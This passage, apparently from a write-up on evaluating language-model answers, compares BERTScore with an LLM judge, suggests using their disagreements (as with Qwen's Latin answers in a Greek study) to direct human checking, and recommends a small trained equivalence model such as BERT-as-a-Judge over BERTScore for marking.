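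BERTScore and a judge have different weaknesses, so strong disagreement between them can also help identify answers that people should check. In the Greek study, human graders could start with Qwen's Latin answers, which the judge rated highest among the four models' answers and BERTScore rated lowest. The graders could then establish whether the judge was too generous or BERTScore was penalising good answers for different wording.

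None of this justifies using BERTScore to mark individual answers right or wrong, or reporting its average as the percentage of correct answers. If a large language-model judge is too expensive for marking answers, a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers, such as BERT-as-a-Judge, is a better substitute than BERTScore.
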